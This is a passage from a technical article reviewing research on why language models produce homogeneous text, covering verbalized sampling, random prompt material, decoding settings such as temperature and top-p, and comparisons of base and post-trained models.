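For jokes, just asking for a list produced nearly all of the improvement. For stories, asking for a list made almost no difference, while verbalized sampling helped somewhat. The basic version of verbalized sampling lowered quality, though less in larger models.

The researchers also compared a 70-billion-parameter model before and after post-training. The base model's poems had a diversity score of 45.4 percent. After preference tuning, poems from direct requests scored 10.8 percent, and poems from verbalized sampling scored about 30 percent, two thirds of the base model's score. Much of the variety was therefore still available after post-training, even though direct requests didn't bring it out.

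It is less certain whether the probabilities matter. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models for as many valid answers as possible to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93 percent of the valid ones when asked for a plain list and 87 percent with verbalized sampling. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92 and 94 percent, respectively. But these questions had short factual answers, so a list may work better for them than for stories.

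### Random words in the prompt

Another approach is to put random material in the prompt. Smith, in *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!*, asked five Claude models from the 4.5 and 4.6 generations for random first names about 37,500 times. Opus 4.5 answered a simple request for a male name with "Marcus" in all 100 trials. Across the five models, prompts without random material produced 288 different names. Adding 16 random characters raised this to 672, but adding 64 raised it only to 593. Random English words produced the most names, nearly 800. Even so, in one setting Opus 4.5 answered "Marcus" 111 times in a row, although each prompt contained a different string of 32 random characters.

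Asking for diversity could also reduce it. Half of Smith's prompts told the model to imagine all names from every culture and period as equally likely. This more than doubled the number of different names overall, but Sonnet 4.5 gave "Amara" for 48 percent of female names and "Hiroshi" for 20 percent of male ones. The entropy of its names fell from 3.9 to 3.1 bits.

Zhang, Xin and Zhong (2026), in *Where You Inject Diversity Matters*, explain why more randomness in the prompt need not mean more variety in the output. If $Z$ is the added material, the entropy of the output splits into two parts:

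$$H(Y \mid X) = I(Y;Z \mid X) + H(Y \mid X,Z)$$

The first part is the variation from the added material, and the second is the variation from sampling. Dividing the first part by $H(Z \mid X)$ gives the share of the added variety that reaches the output. A string of 64 random keyboard characters holds about 420 bits, but choosing among 800 equally likely names takes fewer than 10. The string has far more randomness than the task can use, so the result depends on whether the model turns different strings into different choices. Across five open-ended tasks and four models, Zhang, Xin and Zhong got more variety by giving each response its own short outline of features such as tone, perspective and focus.

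A few random words may be enough to get most of the benefit. *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts* (2026) found that adding a random word or sentence before the prompt made answers more varied, but adding more words did not make them significantly more so.

In the appendix to *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, Luo, King and colleagues instead insert words while the model is writing. Across five sets of prompts, this raised a diversity score from 0.27 to 0.70 for GPT-5.1 and from 0.27 to 0.65 for Gemini 3. The gain was much smaller for creative writing, where Gemini 3 went from 0.52 to 0.55. In a separate brainstorming test, adding "Think outside the box" to the prompt raised one model's score only from 0.64 to 0.67.

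Random material can make repeated answers differ, but it tells a model nothing about what the user wants.

### Knowing the odds and drawing from them

Verbalized sampling asks a model both to state a distribution and to sample from it. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, show that a model can identify a distribution correctly and still sample from it badly. They told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to toss a biased coin that should land on heads 0.5 percent of the time. The model gave heads a probability of 67.8 percent. It correctly identified the type and settings of the distribution for five of the six common types tested. Larger models without additional training sampled no better, and the best method that didn't involve training removed only 19 percent of the error.

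Arabi and colleagues then trained the small model with a reward for each answer $x_i$ in a group:

$$A_i = 2\left(q(x_i) - \hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)\right)$$

Here $q(x_i)$ is how often the answer should appear, and $\hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)$ is how often it appears among the other answers in the group. If 67.8 percent of the others are heads, another heads gets a reward of about −1.35. Training with this reward reduced the probability of heads to 4.1 percent, which is still eight times too high. Coin tosses are much simpler than prose, but the result suggests that an instruction to "sample at random" may not do much on its own. In verbalized sampling, the variety may come mainly from writing out several alternatives.

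In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by having an ordinary program make the random choices. For a story, the model first names up to four decisions, such as the setting and the narrator. It lists options for the first decision, and the program picks one at random. The model then lists options for the next decision that fit the earlier choices, and after the last pick, the model writes the story. When Claude Opus 4.8 chose from its own lists instead, diversity fell from 10.6 to 5.3 for chat requests and from 10.1 to 6.8 for stories, because the model tended to pick options near the middle of each list.

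Geng and colleagues compared this method with others on Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, using 256 responses to each prompt. The scores below can be read as the effective number of different responses, counting only those that reach at least 95 percent of the average quality of direct answers.

| Method | Opus 4.8, chat | Opus 4.8, stories | GPT-5.5, chat | GPT-5.5, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.8 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
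| Random string | 2.9 | 6.1 | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| Verbalized sampling | 4.1 | 6.9 | 5.1 | 8.2 |
| Random persona | 5.5 | 8.4 | 3.2 | 6.7 |
| Plain list | 7.9 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Choices by an outside program | 13.1 | 11.8 | 9.9 | 11.1 |

The random string comes from *String Seed of Thought* (2025), which has a model use such a string to guide its choices. The string helped GPT-5.5 very little. Verbalized sampling still beat direct requests on these newer models, but a plain list did better for chat. Lists worked less well for stories because quality dropped, and only 19 percent of Opus 4.8's listed stories met the standard.

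These results partly support the view that sameness comes from a model's early choices. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time can produce many good alternatives when something outside it makes those choices. However, the story scores cover eight features: premise, genre, setting, main character, narrator, tone, imagery and resolution. A set of stories could score well on most of these and still share sentence rhythms and stock phrases.

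### Different stories in the same voice

Examples from Zhang, Yu and colleagues show how this can happen. Direct requests for a story with the opening "Without a goodbye" produced three in which a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves a cold bed. Verbalized sampling produced stories about a friend who emails that he is moving to Patagonia, the death of the last star, and a DJ who collapses mid-song. These plots have little in common, but all three passages list what didn't happen before describing what did. The email contains no apology and no "I'll miss you", the star's end "wasn't a violent explosion", and the music stops with "Not a fade-out, not a final crashing cymbal".

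Geng and colleagues' method had a similar result. For a horror story set in a Singapore apartment block, it was the only method that produced stories in the second person. In their printed example, the water in the flat tastes "Not foul—full". Human writers use the same device, and these are only a few passages, so they illustrate a shared habit but don't show how common it is.

Personas can also vary some parts of the writing while leaving others repetitive. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B wrote introductions for many different characters. The characters differed consistently, but 13.6 percent of the introductions began with the same sentence once names and numbers were removed. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) found that prompts for diversity made the numbers and vocabulary in teaching materials more varied but hardly changed the mix of teaching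 methods. Even the leading models' materials overlapped in wording 66 percent more than human-written ones did.

*emb-diversity* (2026) measured content and style separately in about 800 human essays and 800 by language models on the same topics. The average distance in content between two essays was 0.825 for humans and 0.824 for models, but the average distance in style was 0.348 for humans and 0.089 for models. The comparison didn't test prompts that ask for variety, but it shows that model essays can be as varied as human ones in content and still sound much more alike.

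## Whether sampling picks the most probable text

Chatbots normally draw their tokens at random, and a long random draw almost never produces the most probable text. This conflicts with the popular explanation, which assumes that a model fills the gaps in a short prompt with the most probable words.

### A coin that favours heads

Suppose a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, because heads is more likely on every flip. Yet the probability of that sequence is only $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 37,600. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less likely, because replacing a head with a tail divides the probability by nine. However, there are about 17 trillion such sequences, and together they have a probability of 13 percent. The number of heads is between 85 and 95 in 94 percent of tries.

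The all-heads run is the mode. The runs that usually turn up belong to the *typical set*, the sequences whose average surprisal per symbol is close to the entropy of the source (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, *Locally Typical Sampling*, 2022). This coin has an entropy of 0.47 bits per flip. A run with 90 heads has the same average surprisal, while the all-heads run has only 0.15 bits. As sequences get longer, nearly all of the probability falls in the typical set.

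The proof assumes a source that never stops and keeps the same statistics throughout, which isn't true of a chatbot, but similar arithmetic applies to prose. Suppose the most likely token had a probability of 0.9 at each of 200 steps. Sampling would pick it every time in only one in 1.4 billion texts.

Typical runs of coin flips differ in order, but nearly all have about the same share of heads. If heads stands for a stock phrase that a model uses at nine out of ten opportunities, almost every text will be full of that phrase, though no two texts are the same. Random sampling therefore reproduces the model's habits even when it avoids the single most probable text.

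### Settings that favour likely text

Some settings do move the output towards the mode. The table applies them to the coin.

| Setting | Chance of heads on each flip | Chance of 100 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 90% | 1 in 37,600 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 98.8% | 29% |
| Temperature 2 | 75% | 1 in 3 trillion |
| Min-p 0.1 | 90% | 1 in 37,600 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 100% | 100% |
| Greedy choice | 100% | 100% |

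Top-p at 0.9 removes tails, because heads alone reaches the required 90 percent. The effect is usually milder with a real vocabulary, but top-p can still remove up to a tenth of the probability at every step.

Greedy choice finds the mode for the coin but may miss it in prose, because a likely first word can lead to a long series of unlikely ones. *Beam search* looks further ahead by keeping several partial texts, extending each by a token, and retaining only the most probable results.

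Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, tested what happens when a program seeks probable text in this way. They had the base model GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web pages, generating 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method. The table gives the average surprisal per token, converted to bits, and the share of passages that ended in a loop, repeating the same phrase at least three times in a row.

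| Method | Surprisal per token | Ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 3.6 bits | 0.28% |
| Greedy choice | 0.6 bits | 73.66% |
| Beam search with 16 partial texts | 0.6 bits | 28.94% |
| Top-k 40 at temperature 0.7 | 1.8 bits | 8.86% |
| Top-k 40 | 2.8 bits | 0.78% |
| Top-p 0.95 | 3.7 bits | 0.36% |
| Plain sampling | 4.5 bits | 0.22% |

When Holtzman and colleagues used beam search to continue a news story about unicorns in the Andes, the model kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. The model gives a phrase a higher probability each time it appears, so such loops sustain themselves. Plain sampling instead produced incoherent text about "Bolivian Cavalleros". They attributed the incoherence to sampling improbable tokens and proposed top-p sampling as the remedy.

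Meister and colleagues attribute the dullness of high-probability text to its low information content, since a reader who can predict every word learns little. As an extreme case, they cite a study of machine translation in which the most probable output was usually an empty text. Their method keeps the words whose surprisal is closest to the entropy at that point. If one word has a probability of 0.2 and 80 others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 5.8 bits. The rare words have a surprisal of 6.6 bits and the likely one only 2.3, so the method would consider the rare words first. But when the model is nearly certain of the next word, only likely words qualify. In a test on stories by GPT-2 Large, human raters gave every method an average score between 4.09 and 4.15, while human stories scored 4.12.

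These findings explain why greedy choice and beam search produce bland text, but they provide little evidence about the default voice of current chatbots. GPT-2 Large was not post-trained as an assistant, and its worst loops came from methods that don't sample randomly. Chatbot prose can seem generic even when it has no loops and is generated at ordinary sampling settings.

### Why a higher temperature doesn't help much

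Since a low temperature moves text towards the mode, a high one should restore variety, but it also makes bad tokens more likely. For example, for the first word of an answer, a model might give 98 percent of the probability to one token, 1 percent to 20 good alternatives combined, and 1 percent to 50,000 tokens that make no sense there.

| Temperature | Favourite | Good alternatives | Bad tokens |
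|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| 1.5 | 35% | 4% | 61% |

Raising the temperature barely increases the probability of the good alternatives, because there are so many more bad tokens. If exactly the top 21 tokens were good, a program could delete the rest and raise the temperature to 3, which would give the good alternatives 62 percent of the probability. But the program would need the correct cutoff, and this only works if all the good tokens rank above the bad ones.

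Raising the temperature can even make whole texts less varied, because programs apply it to each token separately. In a toy example from *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), the first word is A with a probability of 0.9 or B with a probability of 0.1. A leads to 1,000 equally likely endings and B to only one. At a temperature of 1, the texts have an entropy of 9.4 bits. At a temperature of 2, B's share grows to 25 percent, so its only text appears more often and the entropy falls to 8.3 bits. Applying the temperature to whole texts would instead raise the entropy to 9.9 bits, but the program would have to compare every possible text.

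Moderately raising the temperature does little to make short stories more diverse. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) compared the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained for diversity, at temperatures from 0.8 to 1.2. The ordinary model's stories at 1.2 were still much less diverse than the trained model's at 0.8. A higher temperature slightly increased the range of names, styles and tones in the trained model's stories, but hardly changed their genres.

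### Good words among bad ones

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, trace this problem to the shape of the model's distribution. They measure *validity* as the total probability that a model gives to acceptable answers, and *diversity* by how evenly it spreads that probability among them:

$$\text{validity} = \sum_{y \in V} p(y \mid x), \qquad \text{diversity} = \frac{e^{H}}{|V|}$$

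Here $V$ is the set of valid answers and $H$ is the entropy, in nats, of the model's choice among them. If a model is asked to name a US state and answers California half the time and Texas the other half, its validity is 1, because every answer is a real state, and its diversity is 2/50, or 0.04.

A model lacks *order calibration* if it ranks some bad tokens above good ones, so that no cutoff can separate them. It lacks *shape calibration* if it doesn't give each token a probability proportional to the number of valid answers that start with it. For example, a model asked to name a US state has order calibration but not shape calibration if it ranks all 50 states above every wrong answer but names California nearly every time.

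Researchers studying order calibration forced the model Qwen3.5-35B to use a chosen token at one point in a story, completed the text greedily, and had a language model judge the result. After "In", the model's first choice was "2045", which led to a good story about the last library. The token ranked 10,002nd, "Eco-Station", led to a story that the judge gave full marks. But the token ranked 208th produced "Ineeded to write a story, so I did", and the 508th was a Chinese word in an English sentence. A cutoff low enough to include "Eco-Station" would also include many bad tokens.

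An unusual word didn't necessarily lead to an unusual story, either. The Eco-Station story was about a human called Elara, and a story that opened with "In cartoons", from a token ranked 42,273rd, was about a girl called Elara. The same name appeared in story after story from direct requests in the paper that introduced verbalized sampling. Greedy completion probably exaggerates this sameness, but the example suggests that one rare token may not be enough to steer a model away from its usual choices.

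The problem grows with the length of the text. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that if at many steps any cutoff must either exclude good continuations or admit bad ones, a rule that produces almost only valid texts must exclude most of the valid texts. The losses multiply across steps, so a rule that discards a tenth of the good continuations at each of 50 steps can produce only 0.5 percent of the valid texts. Their proof assumes that the program draws evenly from the tokens it keeps, but real sampling picks the unlikely ones less often, so it can keep more of them.

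A second theorem, about temperature, assumes that all the good tokens rank first but that probabilities fall by a constant factor from each token to the next. Suppose a text has ten steps with two good tokens each, and 99 percent of texts must be valid. At each step, the probabilities must then be at least as uneven as 0.9 for the first good token, 0.09 for the second, and 0.01 for everything else. The diversity of the whole text can't exceed about 2 percent. This result depends heavily on the assumed shape, since two good tokens with probabilities of 0.495 each would be just as valid and far more varied. The researchers found that the scores of the top tokens in real next-token distributions fell roughly this way.

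They also tested tasks in which they could list every valid answer, such as naming a random state or writing random digits. For Llama 3.1 8B, a cutoff that kept as many top-ranked tokens as there were valid next tokens achieved perfect validity and diversity on the states task. The model had ranked the valid tokens first, and ordinary cutoffs failed because they kept too many or too few. When the digits had to satisfy a condition on their sum, even this cutoff fell short because valid and invalid tokens were mixed together in the ranking.

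Across the 14 models in the study, from families including Qwen, Llama and Olmo, larger models were only modestly better at ranking tokens. When cutoffs were strict enough that 80 percent of the retained tokens were valid, larger models did not reliably keep more of the valid tokens. In a separate test, the researchers sampled the first two steps only from tokens they had already found to be valid, then let the model continue as usual. This gave a diversity score of 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best top-k setting, 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for top-p. The scores varied widely between prompts, but the result suggests that ordinary cutoffs missed good alternatives early in the text.

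The researchers could not inspect GPT-5.5's probabilities, so they asked it to "Name a random city in the world" many times at its default settings. The vast majority of its answers were "Valparaíso, Chile", with or without access to the user's earlier chats. Valparaíso is surely not the city people write about most, so the model's most frequent answer need not be the most common one in human text.

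The study's definition of diversity treats all valid answers as equally desirable. That makes sense for a random city, but not for a story, where some openings are better than others. People asked for a random state would probably favour a few too, so a low score doesn't by itself show that a model's answers are less varied than people's.

### A river in four answers out of five

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) examined how similar language models' answers to real requests are. They collected 26,070 open-ended queries from WildChat, 58 percent of which asked for creative content. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these queries, and their main results cover 25 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Each model answered each query 50 times at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. The researchers used embeddings to score the similarity between answers,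 with 1 as the maximum.

In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same query was above 0.8. Random pairs of answers to different queries scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Jiang and colleagues describe their settings as "maximally aggressive sampling", but in the coin example, top-p at 0.9 made every run identical. When they used min-p at 0.1 with a temperature of 2.0, fewer pairs scored above 0.9, but 61 percent still scored above 0.8.

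Answers from different models were also similar: the average similarity between two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both described a phone case with the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". The 50 most similar answers to a query came from about eight models on average.

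In a reply, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that using answers to unrelated queries as the baseline makes the effect look larger than it is. Two answers to the same query share a topic and often a format, even if their ideas differ. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they found that pairs with different ideas already had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. The 61 percent that Jiang and colleagues found is still two to three times as high, so the shared query doesn't explain all of the similarity. But an average of 0.71 between two models may reflect little more than the fact that they answered the same query.

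In their reply, Schaeffer and colleagues also question whether min-p was a fair test of what sampling can do. They cite an earlier reanalysis of human ratings collected by min-p's inventors, which found no advantage for min-p over simpler methods in diversity or quality. If min-p doesn't increase variety in general, its failure here doesn't show that other methods would fail.

The problem seems to persist in newer models. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors about 12 topics. The average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was 0.805, in line with the original study. For "Write a metaphor about time", 80.5 percent of the 750 answers compared time to a river, as did 85 percent of the answers that offered only one metaphor. Jiang and colleagues had described two groups of answers, rivers and weavers, but in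 the data they shared with Schaeffer and colleagues, rivers appeared in 90 percent of answers and weaving in only 3 percent.

Neither study compared the models with people. The river has been a metaphor for time since at least Heraclitus, so many people might choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but abandoned the comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

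### Decoding with entropy

Newer decoding methods try to use the entropy of the distribution to decide how freely to sample. There is a limit to what they can gain. *Information-Theoretic Foundations of Online Temperature Sampling* (2026) treats sampling as a search for the distribution $q$ with the highest entropy that stays within a budget for implausible words:

$$\max_q H(q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad -\sum_w q(w)\log p(w) \le \gamma$$

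Here $p$ is the model's distribution and $\gamma$ is the largest average surprisal allowed. The solution is proportional to $p(w)^{1/T}$, which is temperature sampling with $T$ determined by $\gamma$. If the model's probabilities are the only measure of plausibility, no other rule can produce more variety within the same limit. A method can do better only if it uses other information, such as how the text would continue after each word.

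*Top-H* adjusts its cutoff to the model's uncertainty. It adds tokens from most to least probable and stops before their entropy exceeds a set fraction of the original entropy, normally 0.4. In the earlier example, where "dark" has a probability of 0.5 and "cold" and "long" have 0.25 each, the limit is 0.6 bits. "Dark" and "cold" together would have 0.92 bits, so Top-H keeps only "dark", as greedy choice would. It keeps more tokens when many are plausible.

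The main benefit of Top-H is that it keeps text coherent at high temperatures. *Top-H Decoding* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 3B and Phi-3 Mini, with GPT-4o as the judge. On a set of general requests, Top-H raised Llama's win rate by up to 17 percent over min-p. As the temperature rose from 1 to 2, Llama's win rate fell by 34 percent with top-p but by less than 4 percent with Top-H. These win rates measure quality, so they don't show that repeated answers became more varied.

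Another method, *Top-b* (2026), also widens its cutoff when the model is uncertain. It consistently produced text with lower entropy than top-k, top-p and min-p, and its results varied less from run to run. That may suit a user who wants reliable answers, but someone trying to avoid a default voice needs more variation.

Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, multiply each token's probability by $e^{-\alpha H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the next few tokens that would follow it. They set $\alpha$ so that this entropy matches that of human text on average. If the model tends to wander into gibberish, $\alpha$ is positive and favours tokens with more predictable continuations, while a negative $\alpha$ does the opposite for a model that tends to repeat itself. In tests of creative writing, a language model used as a judge rated the results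 above those of top-p, top-k and min-p, and they also scored higher on automatic measures of diversity.

A simpler version from a blog post, Count Bayesie's *Making LLMs Better at Creative Writing using Entropy*, always favours tokens that leave many options for what comes next. It multiplies each token's probability by the entropy of the following step, scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose "Once" has a probability of 0.5 but is almost always followed by "upon", so its entropy is 0.05, while "Rain" has a probability of 0.1 and an entropy of 0.8. Their scores are 0.025 and 0.08, so "Rain" becomes about three times as likely as "Once". The blogger found the resulting stories refreshing, but printed only a few samples and measured nothing. The method could help avoid stock openings, though the text it picks can still be in the model's usual voice.

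### Peaked choices within varied text

The difference between the mode and the typical set disappears when a distribution is peaked enough. If a coin lands heads 99.99 percent of the time, 100 flips come up all heads in 99 percent of tries. Even at a temperature of 2, they come up all heads in 37 percent of tries.

Ordinary prose is rarely this predictable from word to word, so sampled texts nearly always differ in their wording. A larger choice, such as which metaphor to use, can still have one highly probable option. A model can express the idea that time is a river in thousands of ways, each improbable, and still use that metaphor in 85 percent of its answers. The claim that a model writes the most probable text is therefore false for exact wording but close to true for choices like this one.

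Low temperatures, strict cutoffs and greedy decoding make sampling favor the most probable options, and users can often change these settings. But if the model gives one option 98 percent of the probability, plain sampling picks it almost as reliably as greedy decoding does, and a temperature high enough to change that may ruin the text. In that case, the default voice must come from the distribution itself. A preference for familiar text in post-training could produce such a peak. So could a prompt with only one natural answer, though a request for a random city has thousands of natural answers.

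## Whether the default voice comes from pretraining or post-training

If a model's probabilities already favour its default voice, some stage of training must have caused this. Several developers publish both a base model and the assistant they made from it, so researchers can look for that stage by giving both the same prompt. Most comparisons find that the assistant's answers are less varied than the base model's and further from human writing in style. One finds the same stylistic excess in base models and attributes it to the kind of prompt. The studies measure different faults, though, so their findings conflict less than they seem to.

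### Losing variety stage by stage

Earlier researchers agreed that post-training reduces output diversity but disagreed on which stage is responsible. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, cite studies that attributed the loss to supervised fine-tuning in reasoning tasks, preference tuning in stories, and the reward step in other creative tasks. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found less varied grammar and vocabulary in news text by newer assistants than in text by older base models, but the two groups differ in much more than post-training.

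Karouzos and colleagues followed the open model Olmo 3 7B through three courses of post-training. The "Think" version was trained on reasoning and answers written by two other models. The "Instruct" version started from the fine-tuned Think model and was trained on a broader mix of sources. The "RL-Zero" version was trained from the base model with reinforcement learning, without example answers or preference tuning. Each version answered every prompt in 15 sets of tasks 16 times, at a temperature of 0.6. The table shows how much each stage changed the average distance in content between answers, as a percentage of the base model's average.

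| Version | Example answers | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came from imitating example answers. Typicality bias is a theory about preference tuning, so it can't directly explain a loss that happened earlier. However, the two models that wrote Think's examples had already been post-trained and may have passed on their own lack of variety. The RL-Zero result shows that post-training doesn't have to remove much variety.

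For stories, the effective number of different answers among the 16 fell from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6 in Think and Instruct. But a language model used as a judge preferred their stories to the base model's in more than 97 percent of pairs. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories and won only about half its comparisons. Some of the lost variety was therefore probably bad writing. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't measure how much, but on tasks with checkable answers they could separate the loss of incorrect answers from the loss of variety among correct ones. When they counted only correct answers, 83 percent of the loss remained in a test of following formatting instructions, but less than 10 percent remained in one coding test.

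The Think model's stories also became more varied in wording but more alike in content. A score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, and the average distance in content fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The low starting score for wording may be partly due to the temperature, since the base model's developers recommend 1.0 and base models tend to repeat themselves at lower settings.

Nik Khah and Bahreini also measured which stage of post-training made models' stories more predictable. They scored each model family's stories with the other family's base model. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo-2's stories were 9.2 percent less surprising per token than its base model's, and Zephyr's were 24.9 percent less surprising. Preference tuning slightly reversed this effect, so in these small models too, most of the change came from imitating examples. Predictability isn't the same as any of the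 three faults, but it comes closest to overuse, because familiar phrases are easy to predict.

### Settling on a topic before the first word

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey measured how uncertain a model is about the next token. For the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B, the median entropy was 0.02 nats per token on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text, equivalent to choosing among 1.02 and 5.7 equally likely tokens, respectively. Both figures come from the same post-trained model, so the gap between them doesn't show what post-training changed.

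In a second experiment, five models answered the same 20 prompts, and both the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B processed all the answers. The post-trained version had much lower entropy on its own answers than on the others, especially when they appeared as the assistant's turn in a chat. The base version had nearly the same entropy regardless of which model wrote the answer. Since both versions processed identical text, the difference must come from post-training. In another model, OLMo-3 32B, the effect first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, and only in the assistant's turn. Preference tuning extended it to text outside that turn, and reinforcement learning strengthened it.

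The researchers traced part of the effect to how a model reacts to the token it has just read. Let $H$ be the entropy before a token, $S$ the token's surprisal and $\Delta H$ the change in entropy after it. Then approximately

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} = a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

A token that is more surprising than expected raises the model's uncertainty about what follows, and a less surprising one lowers it. When a model samples at a temperature of 1, the surprisal $S$ equals the entropy $H$ on average, so these effects roughly cancel out. The constant $\beta$ was near zero for the base model, and also for the post-trained model on web text. At the start of a chat reply, $\beta$ was strongly negative for the post-trained model, so its uncertainty fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

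Low entropy per token doesn't by itself make a reply generic. If nine out of ten tokens in a 500-token reply are certain and every tenth is a choice between two equally likely options, the median entropy per token is zero, yet the model can write $2^{50}$ different replies, about a quadrillion. Those replies might all be about pizza, or they might cover thousands of different foods.

Asvin G. and Lindsey therefore also measured output diversity directly, by counting topics. They gave both versions of Llama eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled each 50 times at a temperature of 1. For all eight prompts, the post-trained model's most common topic came up more often than the base model's, and the post-trained model covered fewer topics overall.

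One experiment tested whether the model settles on a topic before it starts writing by supplying the first words of the reply. After "Think of a food", for example, the reply began with "Haggis is". The post-trained model wrote the rest with higher entropy than when the same words followed a request to describe haggis. This happened for all eight topics, as would be expected if the model had been about to write about something else. The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because the supplied words narrowed down a reply that could have been about many things. A simpler explanation for the post-trained model's result is that "Haggis is" is an awkward way to start a reply to "Think of a food". A fairer test would supply an equally awkward opening about the topic the model usually chooses.

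Entropy also depended on the character the model was playing. When the researchers told Llama to write as one of several characters, its entropy was lowest on text it had written in the same character, and lowest overall when that character was the default Assistant. The base model showed a much weaker effect. Other characters raised the entropy only slightly, so asking the model to write as a pirate, for example, doesn't raise its entropy to the base model's level.

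Reading its own text had essentially no effect on a model at about 2 billion parameters, and the effect was largest at about 70 billion. These models are well behind the best models of late 2026, and the results don't show whether the trend continues.

### Turning uncertainty into different meanings

Cheng and colleagues give a more favourable account of post-training, using a measure of total uncertainty that includes the length of a reply. They gave the base and post-trained versions of three models 100 prompts for each of four tasks, and sampled 100 answers to each prompt. The table shows their results for stories, where "options" is the effective number of choices per token and total uncertainty is in nats.

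| Model | Options, base | Options, post-trained | Total, base | Total, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 4.0 | 2.1 | 445 | 454 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2 | 3.1 | 1,320 | 471 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.7 | 2.2 | 692 | 892 |

All three models had fewer options per token after post-training. Gemma's total uncertainty per story still rose by 29 percent, because its stories became longer and each extra token adds some uncertainty. A higher total therefore doesn't necessarily mean a wider range of stories.

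Cheng and colleagues then used embeddings to measure how much the answers to a prompt differed in meaning, and related this to entropy per token. An increase of one standard deviation in entropy raised the log-odds of their diversity score by 0.688 in base models and by 2.011 in post-trained ones. They conclude that post-trained models turn uncertainty into varied meaning more efficiently. But at average entropy and equal length, post-training lowered the log-odds by 0.325. For example, if a base model with average entropy has a diversity score of 0.30, the equation gives these scores:

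| Entropy per token | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| One standard deviation above average | 0.46 | 0.70 |

Post-trained models are more diverse only when their entropy is at least a quarter of a standard deviation above average. But post-training lowered the entropy per token in all 12 combinations of model and task, which moves models towards the top row. Post-trained models can therefore be more efficient and still produce less variety. The steeper slope may not be a separate effect of post-training. If diversity rises quickly at low entropy and levels off at high entropy, low-entropy models will show a steeper slope even if all models follow the same curve.

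### Human openings, base models and assistants

The studies so far mostly measure output diversity. For overuse, the best comparisons give models a human opening to continue. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) split thousands of texts, from academic articles and news to fiction, blogs and television scripts, into chunks of about 500 words. They gave each model the first chunk and compared its continuation with the human author's second chunk. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 in two sizes.

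GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", at 5.3 times the human rate, and nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", at 2.1 times the human rate. The post-trained Llama models showed similar patterns, but the base models stayed close to human rates. The post-trained and base models also differed in vocabulary. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human writers and put "tapestry" in 23 percent of its texts, whatever the genre. The base models' overused words look more accidental. The smaller base model used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because one text repeated the name 308 times.

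A simple classifier using grammatical features could tell base models' texts from human ones about 75 percent of the time, compared with well over 90 percent for the assistants' texts. A more flexible classifier did better on the base models too, so their writing has some distinctive patterns. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, also gave base and post-trained models the same human openings, and kept only continuations about as long as the human ones. Pangram's detector flagged 98.5 percent of the post-trained models' texts as AI-written but only 9.2 percent of the base models'. Detectors are probably trained mostly on post-trained models' writing, so a low rate doesn't prove that base models write like people. But the base models' texts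 were also closer to the human ones on a second measure, the length of the word sequences they shared with a large collection of text from before 2023. In all five kinds of writing tested, human texts shared the longest sequences, followed by the base models' texts and then the post-trained models'.

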